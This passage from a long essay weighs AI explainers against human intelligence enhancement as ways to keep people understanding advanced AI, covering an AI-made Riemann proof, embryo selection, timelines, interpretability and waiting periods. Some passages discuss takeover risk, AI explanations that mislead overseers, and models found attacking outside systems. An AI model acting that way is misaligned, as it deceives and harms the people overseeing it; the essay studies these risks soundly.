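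András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also wants mathematicians to protect people's ability to understand mathematics, and sees no reason to keep problems unsolved for their sake. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight notes that there is a limit to how fast a person can do mathematics as long as doing it includes understanding it, but thinks that limit is still far off.

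Mathematicians may never digest most results. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, predicts that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer, like Mathlib, and a layer of "Mathslop" that computers have verified but no human has understood. A commenter on LessWrong replied that this sounds transient. The Riemann proof has already moved some way from the second layer towards the first. But it is the most famous result in the subject, and few of OpenAI's 700 manuscripts will attract thousands of contributions in a week.

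Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't just ask a machine for the answers they need and leave the reasons to it, because people who lack crucial understanding can't tell what they need to ask. This is the argument that matters most outside mathematics. It would also apply to someone supervising the target system, who could receive a correct answer to every question and still never ask about what would harm them.

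### How far the case transfers

The Riemann proof had a checker that is close to perfect, which both confirmed the answer and made the proof safe to simplify. Sernau and Claude could remove more than 99% of the code in the compact edition because the theorem statements stayed the same and any faulty shortcut would have failed the check. But if an assistant shortened an explanation of an AI's motives by 99%, it might leave out the one part that mattered, and no program could detect the omission.

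A proof checker also needs a precise statement to check. The Riemann hypothesis has a short one that experts have already vetted, but nobody knows how to write "this system would not seize power if it had a real chance" as a precise claim about a network's weights.

People may not check the statement even when it is easy to inspect. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* examined ten proofs that OpenAI published in the summer of 2026. OpenAI put the statements in separate files totalling 223 lines, or 0.263% of the code. The right expert could read them in an afternoon, but according to the company's own records, no human expert in the field had checked them. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a busy laboratory to do the checking that only people can do.

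A verified answer can also come with an explanation that doesn't match the verified argument. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that the arguments didn't correspond. Someone who read the written proof could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked it. An assistant's account of the target system could mislead people in the same way if tests confirmed its predictions but its description of the mechanism was false.

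In other ways mathematics may make the path look harder than it is. Developers rewarded these systems for correct proofs and didn't train them chiefly to explain, and Alpöge admitted that he had deliberately aimed for length. The readable edition came from the first serious attempt to make the proof easier to follow, and it took less than a week. So the original release is weak evidence about what an AI could do if its training depended on whether people learned from it. The plateau that followed is better evidence of difficulty, although it covers only two days.

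Mathematicians also have time. If Aaronson is right that distilling the ideas will take years, the delay does no great harm, because the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it. A company with a new AI system to deploy is unlikely to wait that long.

Number theorists could eventually apply something like Michie's test to this case. Someone who has learned the method should be able to use it, without Claude, to prove a result that isn't in the Lean files.

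## Biological evidence on how far people could be enhanced

The mathematicians trying to read the Riemann proof are already among the most capable people alive. Better explanations would help them, and more intelligence might too. Advocates of enhancement want to add 30 to 50 IQ points, or 2 to 3.3 standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points). Parents can already buy embryo selection, but it should add fewer than 10 points. Every method that might add 50 points still lacks at least one essential step.

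### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects from the genomes and test results of very large numbers of adults. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

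The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = e(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

n is the number of embryos, and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. e(n) is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents vary half as much as unrelated people.

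R² has to come from comparisons within families. Among unrelated people, a score also reflects advantages that run in families, such as having educated parents, which all of a couple's embryos would share.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that predicted 4.3% of the differences in IQ among 919 young Greek men. Their simulated embryos gave a gain of about 2.5 points for the best of five and 3 points for the best of ten. Scores have improved a lot since then. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026), the American company Nucleus presented a model in September that explains about 19% of the variation among siblings. For ten embryos, that gives

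1.54 × 15 × √(0.19/2) ≈ 7.1 points

The company's own estimate is 7.2 points. Its larger figure, 14.3 points, is the gap between the best and worst of the ten, so only parents who would otherwise have picked the worst would gain that much.

| Embryos | Score predicts 4.3% (2019) | 19% (2026) | 33% (all common variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
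| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 19.8 |

The last column uses Gwern Branwen's estimate, in *Embryo selection*, of how much a perfect score built from common variants could predict. Even with that score and a thousand embryos, the gain would be under 20 points, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos.

Many transfers also fail, so parents often end up with their second- or third-choice embryo. If each transfer had a 50% chance of leading to a birth, selecting with the 2026 score would add about 5 points with ten embryos and 3 with five.

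The gain is an average, and individual children would vary widely around it. Under fairly generous assumptions, Karavani and colleagues calculated that a child from the top-scoring of ten embryos would still have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the population average. They also found that in 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

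A small rise in average IQ can still produce many more people with very high IQs. If every couple used the 2026 score to choose the best of ten embryos, the share of children with IQs above 145 would more than triple. But only 2 to 3% of American babies come from IVF, so if only IVF parents did this, the number of such children nationally would rise by about 6%. Those children would also be no more capable than people who already exist.

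### What critics of the scores dispute

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large study of siblings to estimate that common genetic variants can predict at most 14% of differences in IQ within families. That would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about six IQ points. He notes that one person's IQ score typically changes by eight points between tests taken a month apart. Companies now report results above his estimated limit.

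Much of this disagreement may come from the tests. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, checked its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British health database. The score's correlation with their test results was 0.355 within families, which means it predicted about 12.6% of the differences. That is below Gusev's ceiling. However, the test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice get results that correlate at only about 0.61. Herasight therefore estimated how well its score would predict ability if the test were perfect:

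0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456, or about 21% of the differences

This correction is standard and makes sense here, because parents care more about ability than about performance on a short quiz. But it would also raise Gusev's ceiling on how much the variants can predict, which he based on imperfect tests, so the company hasn't shown that he was wrong.

Outsiders can't fully check Herasight's result because the company withheld the details of its algorithm. But it repeated the analysis with a score that other researchers can reproduce, and reached the same general conclusions. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in predictive power within families, using different data.

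*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) adds that a genetic score depends on the society it came from. For example, scores for educational achievement in 16th-century women would be useless for predicting achievement today. Herasight found no sign that parental education, income or family conflict changed how well its score worked in American children. This suggests that ordinary differences between modern American homes don't much affect the score's accuracy, but it can't show how well the score will work in the society where today's embryos grow up.

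Ancestry makes a clearer difference. Most of the underlying data come from people of European descent, and Herasight's score kept only about 66% of its effect among African American children, which would reduce a gain of seven points to less than five.

Nobody has tested the predictions on adults who were selected as embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), whose author discloses conflicts of interest, says the first baby from polygenic selection was announced in 2021. It also reports Herasight's own estimate that selecting among five embryos adds six points, close to the 5.4 in the table.

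The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that doctors shouldn't yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service. That advice could limit access, but it hasn't stopped sales. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus offers predictions of intelligence. Two researchers wrote in Live Science (2026) that scientists have no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use on embryos.

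Selecting for one trait can change others. For example, researchers have found a genetic correlation between intelligence and anorexia. Herasight's score was associated with fewer ADHD symptoms and was not significantly associated with more autistic traits. These results describe differences that already exist between people, so they are more relevant to a 7-point gain than to a 50-point gain.

### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

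A much larger gain would require selecting many times before anyone is born. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, combine them with others, select again and repeat. Choosing the best of ten each time would raise the polygenic score by about 1.1 of the score's standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for a rise of ten standard deviations, which would take about nine rounds if the genetic variation didn't run out. Nine ordinary human generations, at 25 years each, would take more than two centuries. He thinks a related technique that selects among cells in a dish could achieve the same rise in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

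Benson-Tilsen used a score that predicts a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, so raising the score by one standard deviation would raise IQ by about a third of a standard deviation (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). Raising the score by ten standard deviations would therefore add about 50 IQ points. If the score predicted 19% of the variance, the same increase would add about 65. These figures assume that the relationship between the score and IQ stays linear far beyond the range in which it was measured.

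Another route, chromosome selection, shows why he expects large gains to be possible. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a mixture of the two. Choosing the better copy of all 22 ordinary chromosomes from each parent would raise the child's score by about 3.7 standard deviations in one generation, if the chromosomes contributed equally. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise it by 1.1. With the 2026 score, a gain of 3.7 standard deviations is about 24 IQ points. IVF can't do this because each embryo inherits a random mixture, and one with the better copy in all 44 cases would almost never occur.

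As a third option, researchers could edit many variants in cultured stem cells, discard the cells with mistakes, and make an embryo from a good one. This would be safer than editing an embryo directly, as He Jiankui did in China with twin girls born in 2018. His edits to one gene didn't produce the exact change he intended and may not have reached every cell.

All these routes need a way to turn the chosen cell into a healthy child. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and a cell that has been grown in a dish for months may have the wrong ones. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen wrote that producing the right marks was the main bottleneck.

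Researchers have got further at making eggs from other cells in mice than in people. In 2016 a Japanese team bred mice from eggs it had grown from skin cells in the laboratory. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only seven pups came from 630 embryos. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donor eggs and made the eggs discard about half of the transplanted chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs reached the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, but those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. None of these experiments selected for intelligence.

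Law affects how quickly the remaining steps could happen. In 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Because the child can't consent, researchers would also need strong evidence of safety before a first attempt. Repeated selection without editing might face different rules, but it would still need lab-grown eggs or sperm that are safe enough to produce a child.

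### Why predictions of hundreds of points are disputed

One advocate of gene editing calculated that the human population already contains enough variants to build a genome with a predicted IQ of about 1,700. A simple model shows how anyone could reach such a number. Suppose N variants have equal effects, the effects simply add up, and each favourable version makes up half the copies in the population. Someone who had only favourable versions would then be

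√(2N)

genetic standard deviations above average. With 20,000 variants, that is 200. If the genetic standard deviation is about 12.5 IQ points, the predicted IQ is about 2,600. Each favourable copy would add only an eighth of a point, but people normally have a mixture of good and bad copies that nearly cancel out.

The best evidence for taking some claims about human enhancement seriously comes from farm animals. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, far outside the original range, which shows that selection can produce animals that would never have appeared by chance.

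But weight may be a poor guide to intelligence. A chicken can get heavier by growing more of the same tissue, whereas muscles and bones soon limit how fast an animal can run. A brain also has to fit through the birth canal and get enough energy. Favourable genetic variants may interfere with each other in combinations that no living person has. Heavily bred chickens also have health problems, although breeders could have given up some growth for better health.

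The same advocate accepted most of this. He said an IQ of 1,700 might not mean anything, and that even 300 would probably require changes to other traits. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, so it has no clear meaning for someone far above everyone who has ever lived. He made the narrower claim that one generation of editing could produce people more capable than anyone in history, which is still an extrapolation, but a much smaller one.

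The scores have another weakness that matters more for editing than for selection. Porneso points out that almost all the variants in them lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. Many are probably markers that people usually inherit along with the real cause, which lies nearby. An embryo selected for the marker will usually carry the cause as well, but editing only the marker has no effect. Many rounds of egg and sperm formation could also separate markers from causes, so the score might keep rising after the real gains had slowed.

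### Editing and adding cells in adult brains

Adults can consent to enhancement and wouldn't need to grow up before they could help. In the simple model above, a gain of 50 points would take about 400 favourable edits. An embryo needs these edits in only one cell, which passes them to all its descendants, whereas an adult needs them in billions of brain cells.

Doctors can already edit cells inside a living person. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease by correcting one letter of his DNA. The brain is harder to reach, but in the same year researchers corrected up to about half the copies of a harmful mutation in the cortex of mice treated soon after birth. Each experiment fixed a single serious fault, while enhancement would require hundreds of changes, each with a tiny effect.

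Adult editing would also have less effect because many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing. Suppose 400 edits would add 50 points in an embryo. If each edit reached only half of an adult's cells, and only half of the effect was still possible in adulthood, the gain would be about 12 points. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Researchers would first have to deliver many edits at once without damaging DNA or provoking a dangerous immune reaction.

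Benson-Tilsen also considers adding more than 100 million lab-grown neurons to an adult's brain, though he doesn't estimate the gain in IQ points in his discussion of transplants. In 2013 researchers reported that mice learned faster if they had received human glial cells, which support neurons, as newborns. This doesn't show that an adult human would benefit. The new cells would have to connect usefully to an established brain, and if thinking depends mainly on long-range connections, extra neurons may not help much.

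### Drugs and stimulation

Existing drugs are far easier to test, but their effects are small. A 2020 analysis that combined trials in healthy adults found that modafinil improved performance on mental tasks by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate by about 0.21. Even if these gains carried over fully to general intelligence, they would add only two or three IQ points.

Extra effort can also make people feel more effective than they are. In a 2023 experiment, 40 volunteers took stimulants or a placebo and then chose which items to pack into a knapsack of limited capacity. The drugs made them work harder but choose worse, which would be a bad result for someone trying to judge whether an AI is safe.

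In 2022 researchers reported that four days of weak electrical stimulation improved older adults' recall of word lists for at least a month. Benson-Tilsen expects methods like this to remove obstacles to clear thinking without raising anyone's peak ability. Giving people more good days might still be valuable.

He is more interested in signalling molecules that might switch on whole networks of genes, as hormones do. In principle, a drug could reopen a childhood period of rapid learning. He says he hasn't studied this enough to know whether it makes sense, and some connections the brain removed in childhood may be gone for good.

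### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or to stimulate them. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease could converse at about 32 words a minute, with 2.5% of the words wrong. The same year, Neuralink's first volunteer controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second. Devices may well be faster now. But ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so these devices mostly restored part of an ability that other people already have.

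Sending information into the brain is harder. In 2021 researchers reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters, but far more slowly than people normally read.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another part of their book's supplement, that faster data transfer wouldn't solve the main problem, since screens already move information into the brain very well. A phone can download the text of a 300-page book, about half a megabyte, almost instantly. Reading it takes more than six hours at 240 words a minute, and learning the ideas in a difficult textbook can take months. The interface would have to change a person's beliefs and skills in a way that fits what they already know. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still a long way from working out how the brain stores beliefs and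 skills.

Other evidence also suggests that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they take in information. In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at Caltech estimated that people's senses take in about a billion bits per second, while their thoughts and actions proceed at about ten bits per second. The exact figures depend on what counts as a bit of thought, but the gap is enormous. A brain interface that delivered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one second would therefore save a mathematician very little of the time needed to understand it.

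An interface might still help if it did some of the thinking, but Benson-Tilsen objects that programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals usefully. He prefers to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can organise themselves around new connections. Long-range wiring makes up about half the volume of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Electrodes could add more such wiring within one brain or between two.

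He guesses that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Implants in 2024 offered fewer than 10,000, and researchers can't simply add more electrodes, because current ones kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so it could be possible sooner. It's unclear how much this would improve difficult reasoning, since two people can already talk.

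Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might speed up AI by giving researchers ideas before anyone could use that understanding to enhance people.

### Whole brain emulation

If whole brain emulation worked, researchers could test changes to a scanned brain in software much more easily than in a living person. IQ would be a poor measure of the gain from emulation, because a thousand fast copies of an ordinary researcher could do a lot without any of them being smarter than the original.

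In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on the diagram correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025 another project mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

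Simulating the slower processes inside neurons may be harder than scanning the brain. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds. Learning and sustained thought depend on those slower processes, so a simulation without them might react correctly to a taste of sugar but be unable to learn.

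A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* thought brain emulation looked closer than Benson-Tilsen suggested, and cited a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another commenter called the market weak evidence because traders on that site have much stronger reasons to bet on questions that resolve soon.

An inaccurate emulation could be worse than none. Benson-Tilsen warns that the brain structures most involved in values vary more in their biology and would need more work to model. Researchers might therefore reproduce a person's reasoning before that person's motives. The result would be a humanlike AI that could copy itself, and much of the case for trusting enhanced people would not apply to it.

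### Future children or living adults

Benson-Tilsen would prefer a method for enhancing adults if one could work within a couple of decades. He focuses on future children because billions of people already have different genomes, and researchers can compare those genomes with test scores to learn which variants go with higher intelligence. No comparable data exist for brain implants, transplants or edits in adults.

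Data on enhancing adults would come slowly. Researchers might spend years developing a treatment, give it to a volunteer, and wait another year to see whether the person had become more intelligent. That would give them one data point, which practice on the tests could distort. Animal studies could help them check safety, but no measure of animal intelligence reliably predicts what would happen in people. Researchers can, however, do much of the remaining work on eggs and sperm in animals and get faster answers.

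Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the connections they had in childhood, and the structures that remain are more rigid. They have less chance to compensate for a sudden change than a developing brain, which can often adjust to a genetic difference as it grows. The skull and the blood-brain barrier also make treatment difficult.

Choosing intelligence genes also has a commercial advantage over adult enhancement, because the technology is almost the same as that for avoiding disease, which many more parents want. Researchers could build on the work of existing fertility clinics and stem-cell laboratories. Adult enhancement is a collection of separate technologies with smaller markets.

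This is a strong case that embryo methods are the likelier way to get a large gain, but the natural experiment covers only the range of genomes that people already have. A child after nine rounds of selection would have a score that no one has ever had, and the only way to find out whether the predicted 50 points were real would be to wait. Benson-Tilsen thinks the existing data make a full test unnecessary. Parents and regulators may reasonably disagree, especially if the first children have unexpected health problems.

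Adult methods may not be faster, though. A method that needed ten two-year experiments in a row would take twenty years to develop, about as long as a child takes to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult enhancement if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because researchers could then try several approaches at once. More money would also let them treat more volunteers in parallel, but they would still have to wait for each result before designing the next treatment.

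## Forecasts of whether either path would finish in time

Enhanced people are probably at least two decades away from being able to help. AI assistants could be ready much sooner, but so could the AI they would help us understand. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI earlier, some by more than a year.

### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare the pace of AI progress in different years, and Anthropic calculates its own version. In autumn 2026 a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version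 of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The answer depends heavily on the analysis. METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't properly check METR's 80% guess because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

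Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

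Most of the forecasters' methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that estimate is too high, the dates from those methods are all too early.

Changing one assumption can also move the date a long way. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model by assuming that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether research has real value, which is hard to measure. In the adapted model, this assumption delays the arrival of AI better than top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The later date would leave more time for using AI to explain AI, but the same weakness would hold back that work, because whether an explanation is true and useful is also hard to measure.

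Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, who helped devise the amplification scheme, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

### How fast interpretability is improving

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years, meaning 2030 to 2035, it would work like an MRI scan for even very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which could be several years before interpretability reaches that level.

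Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic would have found at most about 3% of them, and researchers would still have to work out how the concepts interact.

The 2027 target isn't due yet, but Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. Over the past year it has moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Another is that the team has had to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks on outside computer systems.

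This could help with the 2027 target, which was only about detecting problems. But it probably makes a full explanation of any large model less likely to arrive soon, because a leading team now spends much of its time on something else. The target has also become harder to reach, since a problem that never appears in a model's written reasoning can be found only in its actions or internal activity. Current tools for reading that activity did not improve predictions of ordinary behaviour when Karvonen and colleagues tested them.

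AI could speed up interpretability research by doing some of it. A 2025 forecast predicted that AI would automate open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new approaches, between 2027 and 2030 (a 66% interval). It assumed that this requires AI that can handle tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days.

Progress so far has been towards the fast end of that range. Understanding AI reports task lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a doubling about every 4.7 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that task length had reached roughly 16 hours by May 2026, with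 Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that measurements at that level are noisy. If task length then doubled every 4.5 months, it would pass 40 hours in about November 2026 and 1,000 hours in about August 2028. The forecast therefore still looks reasonable, though its dates may be slightly late.

Automating the research wouldn't necessarily give people much understanding. The forecaster gave only a 5% chance that the research would first level off at a full translation of networks into concepts people use, a 35% chance that it would do so at methods that account for a large part of a network's performance, and a 40% chance that it would do so at results that offer people little or no systematic insight. The forecast also left out the time people would need to absorb the new methods, which might be more than a year. A schedule for getting people to understand the target system would have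 to include that time.

### How likely it is that enhanced people would arrive first

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if dangerous AI may come soon. He uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Here the event is the arrival of an AI likely to take over the world. If the hazard rate is h, the chance that no such AI exists after t years is

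(1 − h)ᵗ

| Years from now | No such AI yet, at 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% |

Suppose enhancement would make the world safe in year 50, and extra work now could bring that forward to year 40. The extra work makes a difference only if the AI would have arrived between those years. If the AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it first arrives in that decade is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the result is about 1%. Benson-Tilsen considers even one percentage point very valuable. If everyone would otherwise die, one point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, out of a population of eight billion.

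But this calculation measures the value of speeding enhancement up, not whether enhancement would arrive in time. The chance that no such AI exists 20 years from now is about 36% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one, so the AI would probably come first at either rate. Twenty years is optimistic, because it assumes that a safe embryo method exists today and that the children could solve the problem as soon as they grew up. If they needed another ten years, the chances would fall to 21% and 4%.

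Both rates are much lower than the November forecasts imply for the next year or two. But a constant rate fits those forecasts poorly, because the risk in later years might be fairly low if AI research stalled. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives within a few years, and otherwise the rate is 5% a year from now on. The chance that the AI has not arrived after 20 years is then 18%, and succeeding in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of finishing before it arrives by about 2.6 percentage points. If the chance of early arrival is 90%, those figures fall to 3.6% and about half a point. The case for enhancement therefore depends mainly on how likely the forecasts of early arrival are to be badly wrong.

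Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced humans could well be ready in time. He rejects confidence above about 80% that a far more capable AI will arrive within 15 years, a figure that roughly corresponds to a 10% chance of arrival each year. He says that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn, is worse at forming good new concepts, and owes most of its skill to copying what people have already worked out. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because slow coding isn't what holds that research back.

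METR's estimate mainly concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't refute the last point. The Riemann proof makes the point about new concepts harder to defend, although human mathematicians developed most of its tools. His doubts are a good reason to treat 2027 as uncertain, but a weaker reason to expect twenty more years.

### Why better explainers also bring stronger AI

AI assistants are more likely than enhanced humans to arrive in time, but they can also make the more capable AI arrive sooner. An assistant that can experiment on a model, write code and interpret the results can help explain that model or help build a stronger one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He warned that this progress, if unchecked, could outrun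 people's ability to understand and control AI.

Even if AI speeds up its own development and the experiments needed to explain it equally, people can fall behind because they don't learn any faster. For example, if a new generation of AI appears every 12 months, and explaining each one takes four months of experiments by AI assistants and four months of study by people, people finish with four months to spare. If AI then doubles the speed of development and of the experiments, a new generation appears every six months and explaining it takes two months of experiments and four of study, so people only just keep up. At four times the original speed, generations are three months apart and explaining one takes five months, so people fall two months further behind with each generation.

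Optimists expect AI-assisted alignment research to keep up as alignment gets harder. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, that 5% produces more and better work as AI improves. Alignment could even benefit more from AI assistance than capabilities research, which needs huge numbers of chips for its experiments. Amodei similarly said in 2025 that outsiders can study many parts of interpretability without large computing resources.

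This reply is good if the aim is to make AI safe and people don't need to understand how. It works less well if people have to understand the result, because the time they need to study it then limits the pace. Better teaching could shorten that time, and so could enhanced people, if any existed. At the fastest pace in the example, people would have to learn in two months what used to take four.

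*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, takes a middle position. Its author thinks that automated alignment research helps a great deal but that safety work still takes time at every stage of AI development. Companies that don't leave enough time before the next stage fail, however good their AI assistants are.

### Whether companies would use their best models for safety

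All this assumes that companies would give the work to their best AI assistants. Most of their human researchers now work on making AI more capable, and companies may well divide up human-level AI in the same way. OpenAI reportedly never gave its alignment team the computing power it had promised. A company in the lead would also probably have a rival a few months behind, so it could always say that it had to keep going.

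Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they use their computing power and have an auditor check it. In their example, a company uses 64% for capabilities research and 4% for all other research, including safety, a ratio of 16 to 1. After the company moves much of its capabilities computing to customers and safety, the ratio falls below 2 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but disclosures like these would show whether a company used its computing power as it had promised.

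Companies might behave differently once the danger was obvious. A firm that spends little on safety now could argue that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify more. Recent evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic has put more of its interpretability work into immediate safety problems and delayed part of its development. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

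The order in which a company puts a new model to different uses may matter as much as the share it gives to safety. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As he words it, this restricts only capabilities work, so interpretability researchers could use the new model immediately and start explaining it before it helped build its successor. However, companies might not give them enough computing power to take advantage of that time.

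### How much time deliberate delay has bought

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research and development would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Waiting periods cause longer delays if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by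 only 126 days*) used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
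| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | Very rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year |

Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. They help explain why waiting periods gain so little time. While researchers wait to use the newest AI model, they keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

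Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. Of the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to adding that much time, and Larsen and Dean say even their extra year would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover. Two or three days is less than 1% of a year. Mathematicians had the Riemann proof for fifteen days without producing a complete readable account of it, although they had a perfect answer to work from.

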